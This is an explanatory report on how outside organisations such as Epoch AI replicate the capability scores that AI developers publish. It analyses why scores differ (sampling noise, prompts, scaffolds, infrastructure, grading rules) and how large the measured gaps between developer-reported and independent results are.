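# Independent replication of the capability scores AI developers report in system cards

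## What does it mean to replicate a system card score, and who does it?

Companies that develop AI models publish test results when they release a model, and a small number of outside organisations repeat some of those tests to check the results. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reported that the model answered 85.7% of GPQA Diamond correctly. This is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. For each question, the expert checkers answered correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did, according to Vals AI, a benchmarking company. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, put the same questions to GPT-5 and measured 84.5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points (the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a measured score). The gap of 1.2 points comes to two or three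 questions, and Epoch found no significant difference. Its test would only have flagged a gap of about 4.3 points or more, so it could have missed a three-point overstatement by a developer.

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's 85.7% is a developer-reported score and Epoch's 84.5% is an independent run. They form a matched pair, provided that both tests used the same model in the same configuration. That condition is easy to miss because the headline GPQA figure in OpenAI's main launch post, *Introducing GPT-5*, was 88.4%, the score of GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer. Comparing that figure with Epoch's 84.5% gives a gap of almost four points that does not measure the accuracy of OpenAI's reporting.

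### What a system card contains

The 85.7% comes from a launch post. The system card is a separate and much longer document where the developer reports its safety testing and says how dangerous it considers the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) first covers everyday safety, meaning how often the model produces forbidden content, invents facts or deceives its user. Some of these measurements use public benchmarks, such as LongFact and FActScore for factual errors. Others use conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, which outsiders do not have.

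The card then covers the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on capabilities that could lead to severe harm. This part contains OpenAI's threshold conclusions, which state whether the model has reached a level of dangerous capability named in the policy. OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It concluded that GPT-5 fell short of High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also combines a suite of safety evaluations with an assessment under the Preparedness Framework.

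OpenAI based its GPT-5 conclusions on a mixture of public and undisclosed tests in each risk area, and GPQA was not among them. For self-improvement, it used public benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) and PaperBench (reproducing published AI research). It also used OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of 20 problems from its own research and engineering, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 scored 2% on it. Outsiders can in principle rerun PaperBench, but they can't see any of the OpenAI-Proof Q&A questions.

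In biology, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a set of questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and never published it. Keeping the questions private makes sense because questions posted online can end up in a model's training data (contamination), and the test then measures memory as well as ability. But secrecy also leaves outsiders with only the developer's account of the result.

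Even on the public tests in the card, some scores cover only part of the test, so they are not directly comparable with someone else's scores on the whole test. OpenAI ran 10 of PaperBench's 20 papers and plotted results for 30 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark that it built.

### Four degrees of checking

People use "replication" for several activities that differ in how much of the original work the checker does again.

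**Recomputing a score from published logs.** A log records each question, the model's answer and how the answer was marked. Anyone can add up the marks again and read the transcripts for grading mistakes. Transcripts can also explain a strange score. Epoch AI reports that an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs of GPQA, although guessing among the four options should earn about 25%. The model often ignored the required answer format, and Epoch's scoring rule gives no credit for such answers. A reader who saw only the percentage might conclude that the model was worse than chance at science.

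Recomputation cannot reveal anything outside the logs, such as runs the evaluator discarded. It is also weak at detecting contamination, because a correct answer can look the same whether the model worked it out or had seen it before. Recomputation is possible only if the logs are published. OpenAI reported its 85.7% in a table without logs, so in the GPT-5 pair only Epoch's score can be checked this way.

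**Rerunning the developer's own setup** means sending the same questions to the same model, with the same prompt, number of attempts and scaffold (the software that gives a model instructions, tools and a loop in which to act). If the new score differs, the developer may have misreported its score, picked the best of several runs, or tested a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from the one it released. Matching scores don't rule out a faulty setup, because a wrong answer key or a leaked question affects both runs equally.

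Developers rarely give enough detail for outsiders to replicate a score. For its 85.7% on GPQA, OpenAI lists high reasoning effort and no tools, but gives neither the prompt nor the number of passes beside the score. It presumably averaged several passes through the 198 questions, since 169 correct answers in a single pass would make 85.4% and 170 would make 85.9%. The Preparedness evaluations in the system card are harder to replicate. OpenAI ran them at the model's maximum "verbosity", a setting for the length of answers, which was higher than anything customers could select, so an outsider could not repeat them even with full details of the method.

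**Running the evaluator's own setup.** The evaluator keeps the questions and the model but chooses the prompt, settings and scaffold, as Epoch AI did with GPT-5. On GPQA, Epoch leaves the system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) empty and asks every model to reason step by step before answering. This makes its results easier to compare across companies than the companies' own figures. If the evaluator's score matches the company's, that also shows the score does not depend on the company's choice of prompt.

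Disagreement between the two scores is much harder to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not tell which ones, because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt or the temperature (a setting for randomness). The gap had shrunk by 2025, when Epoch measured 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.1 against a reported 74.9%. A low independent score can also mean poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out the model's best performance. Epoch points out that its comparison treats its own runs as the true value, so it would not detect a systematic bias in its method. The comparison would also miss contamination, because both parties use the same questions.

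**Testing the same ability with new questions** is the most direct way to catch contamination, especially with a held-out test, whose questions developers have never had. A model that did well by remembering answers should do worse on new questions. It will also do worse if the new questions are harder, so the evaluator needs to know how the two sets compare in difficulty. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, limits the gap between public and hidden scores for the outside submissions it verifies. It accepts a result when the two scores are within 10 points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, but within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are closer in difficulty. A six-point drop would therefore be a warning sign only on ARC-AGI-2.

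Testing a model on new questions cannot confirm the developer's original figure. GPT-5 might score 78% on a fresh set of graduate science questions even if OpenAI's 85.7% on GPQA is correct.

### Who does the checking

Epoch AI does this work the most openly. It launched its Benchmarking Hub in November 2024 and rebuilt it a few months later (Epoch AI, *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). For the benchmarks it runs itself, it stores the prompt, answer and score for each question and puts most of these records online, behind a barrier that keeps out bots that collect training data. It also shares its code or a close equivalent. The runs use Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK government, and Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models. It needs no special access because it reports on models that it can run itself, often on the day of release, but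 this means it can't report on models that a company keeps for internal use.

Not every score in the Hub comes from an independent run. Epoch AI's source list for its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, has 59 entries. Epoch runs 13 of them itself, 32 come from outside leaderboards, and 14 use developer-reported scores. Those 14 include Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, so the Hub relies on developers' reports for one of the benchmarks most relevant to a threshold question.

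Philanthropy pays for most of this. According to Epoch AI's *Our funding*, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. But Google DeepMind and xAI engaged Epoch for model evaluations in 2025, OpenAI commissioned its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and Epoch holds some AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence in such work. Its published logs are more reassuring than that statement, but they are incomplete. Most of FrontierMath is private, and Epoch shows transcripts for only 10 public questions. It shows none for MATH Level 5, an easier mathematics benchmark, because of unresolved copyright discussions.

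**Artificial Analysis** is a company that says it has measured more than 500 models and the cloud services that run them. It names Nat Friedman and Andrew Ng among its private investors. Its Intelligence Index currently draws on nine evaluations. The public site is free, but the company sells market research and custom benchmarking to businesses, so some of its potential customers are companies whose products it ranks. It sometimes tests models before release if the developer allows it, as it did with GPT-5.

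**The ARC Prize Foundation** is a nonprofit that runs only its own benchmarks and does not try to reproduce developers' figures. It argues that self-reported scores differ too much in prompting and choice of tasks for a fair comparison, and it recognises only scores it has measured on hidden tasks. It tests some models before release and, under its testing policy, publishes the results within 30 days of the model becoming public. It spends at most $10,000 on a run and does one run per score, so it has no average like Epoch's to reduce the effect of chance. The hidden tasks have to pass through the developer's servers, so the foundation calls the set "semi-private" and asks every provider not to keep the data.

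The foundation's donors include AI companies, five of which sponsored the third version of the benchmark. The policy rules out special influence for sponsors over tests or future benchmarks, and staff and board members with an interest in a company stay out of decisions about it. The foundation's donation page seems to conflict with this policy, because it offers select donors a place in advisory groups that contribute to "next-gen benchmark criteria". The offer may not extend to the companies under test, but it makes the promise of no influence less clear than it should be.

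**The Center for AI Safety (CAIS)**, a San Francisco nonprofit funded mainly by donations and grants, contributes chiefly by writing tests. It created Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, with the data company Scale AI. OpenAI also used 350 unpublished virology questions from CAIS and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to help assess whether GPT-5 met a threshold. **Academic groups**, usually funded by research grants, write tests too. Researchers at New York University led the work on GPQA, and a Princeton group created SWE-bench. CAIS and the universities mostly work with released models, through the same interfaces as paying customers.

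Developers give earlier and deeper access to organisations they invite. For GPT-5, SecureBio tested a version dated July 13, more than three weeks before the launch. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had three weeks to test the model, along with background information about it and, for some tests, its reasoning traces. These groups mostly ran their own tests, so their work complements OpenAI's scores but does not replicate them. Summaries of their work appear in OpenAI's system card.

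Two government bodies also have this kind of access. **The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** is part of the Department of Commerce, and **the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both are taxpayer-funded, and their access depends on agreements with the companies. OpenAI gave both institutes GPT-5 before release, and they evaluated its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and its safeguards. CAISI's access came under a newly signed agreement that also covers testing after release. AISI also received prototype versions of those safeguards and unpublished details of how OpenAI monitors for biological misuse. AISI maintains Inspect, the software that Epoch uses, and an open version of GPQA that anyone can run in it. The GPT-5 card describes the jailbreaks that AISI found but gives no capability scores from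 either institute.

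## Why can two careful runs of the same test give different scores?

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions, make no mistakes and still publish different scores. Part of the difference is chance, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The rest comes from the evaluators' choices, such as how they word the prompt, how long they let the model reason and how they handle runs that crash. On a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, these choices usually matter little with current models. When the model works as an agent, for instance to repair software over many steps, a single choice can move the score by more than ten points.

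### How much can chance explain?

Statisticians estimate the chance variation in a test score much as they do for an opinion poll. For a proportion p of n questions answered correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.5 points. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the uncertainty is about five points either way.

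Chance affects both runs, so the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. Two runs therefore have to differ by about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

A seven-point margin is too wide for a replication, because the formula assumes the two runs use different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, distinguishes the chance involved in selecting a test's questions from the chance involved in the model's answers on a particular run. If both evaluators use the same 198 questions, the selection raises or lowers both scores equally, and only chance variation in the answers can make the scores differ.

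Suppose a model always answers 150 of the 198 questions correctly, always gets 12 wrong and has an even chance on each of the other 36. On average it gets 168 right, or 84.8%. The formula still gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but only the 36 uncertain questions can change between runs. The number it gets right among them has a standard deviation of √(36 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3 questions, or 1.5 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 3.6, so a gap of more than about four points would be suspicious.

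Repeating the test reduces only the luck in the answers. Averaging 16 passes through the questions shrinks that luck from 1.5 points to about 0.4. The luck in which questions were drawn stays at about two points in this example, so the overall standard error falls only from 2.5 to 2.1. Miller works through a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one pass, two passes cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of passes can cut it by more than two thirds.

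Whether chance in the selection of questions matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. They wrote the paper for NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual formula gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. A replication concerns benchmark accuracy because it checks the developer's score on those particular questions, while a threshold conclusion depends on generalized accuracy because it concerns what the model can do outside the test.

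For the GPT-5 pair in the previous section, a single pass at 84.5% would have a standard error of 2.6 points, and Epoch AI reported 2.2. Most of that 2.2 therefore probably comes from which questions happened to be in the test. OpenAI's score came from the same questions, so Epoch's cut-off of about 4.3 points was probably wider than necessary. How much narrower it should be also depends on how many passes OpenAI averaged.

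Shared questions also help in comparing different models, as long as the models find the same questions hard. Wang (2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about as large as that of a single score, not √2 times as large. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant under the ordinary method. Matching the models question by question and averaging several answers lowers this to between two and four points. The calculation requires the result for every question, which OpenAI did not publish for GPT-5.

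Coding agents' scores also vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold, and its score typically varied by 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives 2.2 points for that score on 500 tasks, which is twice as large because it includes the variation from which tasks are selected, and here every run used the same tasks.

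The attempts diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A small early difference then led the agent to solve the problem in another way. In a similar experiment in *AgentLens* (2026), another coding agent passed 15 of 32 test cases in all five identical runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web development tasks passed in one of two runs with the same settings and failed in the other.

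Detecting small differences between agents takes many runs, but most researchers run each task once. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) that it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

The simple formula can also understate how much scores vary by chance, because it assumes that questions are independent and some tests contain groups of related ones. Miller found that for DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. A narrow error bar is therefore weak evidence that a gap between two scores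 is real.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch's 2024 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's standard error was three points, and part of that came from the chance selection of test questions, which affected both scores. This supports Epoch's explanation that the evaluation settings differed.

### Prompts, sampling and reasoning effort

Evaluators have little to decide when they run GPQA Diamond. They need a prompt, the questions with their four options, and the model settings. Yet when Epoch AI compared four public versions of the test code, no two had the same defaults. Only two of the four prompted the model to think step by step. The default temperature was 0 in one version, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

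Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. At those scores the standard error of a single run is about three points, so chance could produce the whole range. Epoch saw about as much variation when it repeated the test with a single version of the code.

Prompts used to affect scores more, which may explain the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from that period. Epoch says developers' scores on GPQA Diamond have matched independent runs since then.

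Temperature can still greatly affect agents' scores. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both. Evaluators sometimes choose temperature 0 because the model should then always pick its most likely next token and give the same answer each time. But the runs still varied about as much at temperature 0, partly because of rounding and the way servers batch requests, and using it would have understated DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would then get it right every time, and one with a 40% chance would never get it right, so the score would depend more on which questions the test happened to include.

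Current models also reason before they answer, and evaluators can usually set how much effort the models put into it. That setting can fail without anyone noticing. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon's cloud through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, the correct effort setting did not reach the model, which performed the same at all three levels.

A token limit has a similar effect, because a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no answer. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA Diamond properly, and several hosting companies allow fewer. The same problem arose in 2026 when Claude Sonnet 5 took Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The model used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within its output limit. The test's maintainers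 had not turned on a higher limit that might have helped.

Epoch AI notes that some agent products on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways the evaluator can neither see nor correct.

### The scaffold and the machine

On agent tests, the scaffold matters more than any other part of the set-up. It contains the prompts and settings and determines which tools the model has and how it can use them. Epoch found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model.

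Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger effect. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal scaffold they wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a scaffold with more features. The gap of almost 29 points suggests that the model works poorly with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview scored three points higher in R2E-Gym, which its developers had used to train it, than in nano-agent.

An evaluator who reruns a developer's agent test therefore has to choose between using one scaffold for every model and adapting the scaffold to each. A single scaffold makes the scores comparable, but it may suit some models poorly and understate what they can do. Adapting the scaffold brings out more of each model's ability, but the evaluator may end up tuning it to the test. Epoch considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models and recommends leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, for finding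 out how capable the best systems are. Threshold conclusions concern what a model can do at its best, so a low score in a standard scaffold is poor evidence that a developer exaggerated.

The computer the agent works on also affects its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, while the leaderboard's system allowed brief overruns.

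Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six different resource limits. Machine errors caused 5.8% of tasks to fail under strict limits and 0.5% with no limits. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes, and any rise in the score was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that point, it helped the agent solve more tasks by letting it install large software packages and run demanding tests. The score was six points higher without limits than with strict ones. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

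Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps of less than three points unless the set-ups are known to match. It also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it did not measure this. A developer can reserve hardware for its tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

Access to the internet can inflate a score. Many coding tasks use bugs that public projects have already fixed, so an agent may be able to find the published solution. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, blocked most network access and hid the projects' later history while its agents worked. Compared with a standard set-up, scores on SWE-bench Multilingual were less than one point lower for Claude Opus 4.6 but 9.1 points lower for Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. If Cursor's own figures are right, two evaluators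 could agree closely on the older model but differ by about nine points on the newer one because only one of them applied these restrictions.

### Which tasks count, and how many attempts?

Developers have changed how they run the same test from one release to the next. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave the model a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4, it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and switched off the model's reasoning mode. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 it returned to five trials, at maximum reasoning effort. Google averaged ten trials for Gemini 3.

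Running more trials makes a score more precise but does not raise or lower it on average. If Claude's runs vary about as much as Devstral-2's did, going from five trials to 25 reduces the chance variation from about 0.5 points to 0.2. Switching reasoning on or removing a tool, however, can shift the average. Part of an improvement from one Claude model to the next may therefore come from a change in the test, and a reader can't tell how much.

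Since o3-mini, OpenAI has reported SWE-bench Verified scores on 477 of the 500 tasks. Epoch attributes the missing 23 tasks in the o3 and o4-mini evaluations to problems with OpenAI's infrastructure. A model that solves 334 of the 477 tasks scores 70%. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. An outsider who runs all 500 tasks could therefore get a score for this model up to about three points below OpenAI's, even if neither made a measurement error.

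The number of attempts can also change what the score means. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated three scores for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym from the same ten runs: 34.4% of tasks solved on a single attempt, 52.9% solved at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% solved in all five. Developers should therefore state which score they are reporting, and an outside run has to use the same one.

Majority voting is another variant, where the model answers a question many times and the evaluator marks only its most common answer. OpenAI used 64 answers per question when it tested o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary school students, and eight for o3. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped the voting and given the model tools instead.

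The number of votes makes a large difference. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, it scores 60% on average with a single attempt. With ties broken at random, it scores about 71% with eight votes and about 95% with 64. Averaging the attempts would leave the score at 60%. Voting can also lower a score, because a model that gets a question right only 40% of the time will almost always lose a 64-vote count. Even a careful outsider who ran AIME once per question could not have reproduced OpenAI's score for o1.

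The test itself can change too. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers removed eight tasks, corrected 19 and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. They now number versions so that evaluators know what to do with old scores. If the first digit changes, evaluators have to run the test again. If the second changes, they have to regrade the old answers, and if only the third changes, they can keep their scores. Two Terminal-Bench scores are comparable only if the first two digits of their version numbers match.

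### The provider and the checkpoint

Evaluators reach most models over the internet, through an interface run by the developer or a hosting company. Epoch considers the choice of provider the largest source of variation between scores for open models, which many companies host. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond four times each, changing only the provider, and every model's scores differed between providers.

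Some of the differences came from providers that turned away excess requests, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the promised limit. In this experiment, Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, so provider faults lowered the model's score. For its Benchmarking Hub, Epoch normally resolves all errors before publishing a score. OpenRouter paid for the runs on its own platform, though Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

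The faults were more common with a recent model, GLM-4.6, than with the more established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent evaluators because they want to publish soon after a release, when the bugs are worst.

The programming interface can also affect scores. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use its newer Responses interface. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. According to its methodology notes, Epoch AI uses OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface for OpenAI models. If OpenAI's figure is right, Epoch's scores for these models on agent tests may be slightly too low.

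Even when the connection works, the two evaluators may have tested different models. A developer may publish scores for a checkpoint that it never releases, as OpenAI did with the preview of o3. A hosting company may run an open model in a compressed form, or with different software and hardware. Existing methods for detecting compression require a correctly configured local copy of the model and knowledge of the provider's software.

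### Grading, failed runs and the "Rollout Cards" catalogue

Two evaluators can give identical answers different scores. Most test code for GPQA Diamond searches the answer for a letter, and the exact search pattern determines how an untidy reply is scored. Coding tests run the model's code against a set of checks. Other tests use a second language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the score.

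Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, marked published answers again under different rules to measure how much the marking affects the score. On GPQA the score changed by only 1.0 point. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, four marking methods gave scores spanning 4.17 points and disagreed on 274 of 5,064 answers. On tau-bench the choice of grader changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

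The largest change was on MLE-bench, where models enter past machine-learning competitions. The same entries passed 34.2% of the time when beating the median competitor was enough, and 13.3% when only a gold medal counted. Neither figure is a mistake, but a reader needs to know the definition of success to interpret either one.

Scores can also differ because evaluators treat crashes and missing answers differently. An evaluator can count them as failures, which lowers the score, or leave them out, which usually raises it. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used software repositories for testing and training models. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score, and 31 dropped failures without a visible count. Inspect, which Epoch uses, was among the better ones because it stops and shows errors by default, but users can turn this off.

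The three also compiled a catalogue of 37 cases where two conventions share a name but give different results or mean different things. Of these, 22 concern success rates, nine costs or token counts, and six timing. The best-known case involves LLaMA-65B, a model Meta released in 2023, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with more than 14,000 questions. The model scored 63.7% with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8% with a popular public package. The model weights were identical, and the standard error on a test of that size is less than half a point. The whole 14.9-point gap came from differences in the prompt and in how the code extracted the answer.

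On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Meta's score for Llama 3.1 70B differed from a public leaderboard's score by about 18.5 points. Meta had prompted the model to reason step by step. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, the gap was about 22 points. The models in these examples date from 2023 and 2024, and Epoch's results suggest that simple tests have become less sensitive to prompts since then.

The catalogue shows how large the discrepancies can be, but not how common they are, because Masters and colleagues set out to find them. They classify only five of the 37 cases as applying two rules to the same output. Another 13 compare the same model and test across separate runs or reports, so other differences may contribute to those gaps.

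In one case, Masters and colleagues could measure the effect of a single rule, which is that the official score counts a missing solution as a failure. Two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, had public results on SWE-bench Verified with the same version of GPT-4o, and Agentless was 15.6 points ahead. SWE-agent had submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, compared with four for Agentless. When the researchers scored only the submitted solutions, the gap shrank to 13.3 points.

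The treatment of missing solutions therefore explains 2.3 points, about a seventh of the original gap. It is debatable whether those points are an artefact, because an agent that gives up on a task has failed it in most practical senses, while an agent that the evaluator's server cut off has not. The other 13.3 points remain under either rule and come from the two scaffolds and from chance. Masters and colleagues could separate the 2.3 points from the rest only because the SWE-bench archive publishes the submissions from both scaffolds.

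## How often do independent runs differ from published scores?

Measuring how often independent runs differ from published scores requires matched pairs of scores, collected whether or not the scores agree. Only a few researchers have collected such pairs, and their results appear to conflict. Epoch AI compared eight published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs and found no significant difference. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) reports that developers' scores on 15 benchmarks were five points higher on average than independent ones. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where several organisations published the same measure for the same model, and reports gaps of more than five points in about half of them.

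The three results are more consistent than they seem. On a simple multiple-choice test, developers' scores are about one point higher than independent ones. On a wider mix of benchmarks, many pairs of scores probably agree closely, while a minority differ by 20 points or more. For the great majority of published scores, nobody has made a second measurement.

### Eight models on one science test

Epoch compared scores for the best-performing model from each of eight developers, among the models Epoch had also run. It took the developers' figures from release papers, blog posts and model documentation. The last two columns of the table show the gap and the smallest gap that Epoch's test would have flagged, which is 1.96 times the standard error.

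| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Gap | Smallest gap flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
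| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

The largest gaps, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, equal one standard error, about half the test's cut-off. But with a standard error of 2.7 points, the test would detect a three-point exaggeration only about one time in five. The table therefore supports only the claim that no developer overstated its score by a large amount, which is weaker than the match that Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes.

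Six of the eight gaps also favour the developer, and the average gap is +0.7 points. Averaging is a more sensitive test than checking each model separately, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But based on the spread of the eight gaps, the average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the true average could easily be zero.

However, one of the eight pairs, Mistral Large, doesn't belong in the calculation. Mistral did not publish a GPQA result for it, so Epoch used a third party's score that the company had endorsed, and neither score in the pair came from Mistral. Without that pair, the average gap is +1.1 points with a standard error of 0.4, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.1. Seven gaps is a small sample, and dropping a model after seeing the data makes it easier to find an effect, even with a good reason for dropping it. Still, the best reading of the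 table is that developers' scores on this test are about one point higher than Epoch's.

A gap of that size could arise without dishonesty. Epoch gives every model the same prompt, while a developer can choose one that suits its own model. Any small weakness in Epoch's method would also lower all its scores, so the gap would always be in the same direction. A developer's choice of what to publish could have the same effect. Suppose chance typically moves a single run up or down by 1.5 points, and a developer publishes a run only when it scores above the model's true average. The published scores would then be too high by about 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points on average, even though each was a real result. Epoch also looked for signs that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, and found none.

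The study is limited because it uses GPQA Diamond, which is among the easiest benchmarks to run in a standard way, and because the newest model in the table dates from August 2025.

### The average gap across 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (Donahue, 2026) found that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher than independent ones across 194 matched pairs, with a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. Donahue, a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, made this comparison to work out how much to trust the scores before measuring how far Chinese AI models trail American ones.

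The scores came from three public collections. LLM Stats, a website that gathers figures from developers' papers and announcements, supplied 2,315 scores. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 that it had measured itself. Epoch AI's database supplied another 353, of which 177 were developers' own figures and 176 came from outside evaluations. Artificial Analysis accounts for about 97% of the independent scores Donahue had, so if its testing practices lower scores, developers would appear to have exaggerated theirs.

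Most of the work was matching scores across collections, where the same model may appear as "GPT-5 (high)" in one and "gpt-5-high" in another. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model grouped the names and rated its confidence in each match. When confidence fell below 0.85, the pipeline repeated the question three times at rising temperatures and accepted the match if all three answers agreed. It matched benchmark names in the same way, then checked whether the two scores came from the same kind of set-up. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model used for verification, which SPAR lists as a possible source of systematic bias. Repeating the question tests whether the model is consistent, but it doesn't catch errors the model makes every time.

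Matching errors probably inflate the average gap, because developers tend to lead with their strongest configuration and an outsider may have tested a weaker one. For example, a program that matched GPT-5 pro's published score with Epoch's run of the standard GPT-5 would record a gap more than three times too large. Donahue's own audit of the project found 27 methodological issues. The most serious include a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough rules for converting scores to a common scale, and arbitrary thresholds for outliers.

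The outlier rule may not work on benchmarks with few pairs. It flags a pair whose gap is more than three standard deviations from the average for that benchmark, but in a group of n numbers, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's own average. For ten numbers that limit is 2.85. If the pipeline computes the average and standard deviation from the pairs it is checking, it can never flag an outlier on a benchmark with ten pairs or fewer. The 194 pairs average only 13 per benchmark, so several benchmarks may be that small.

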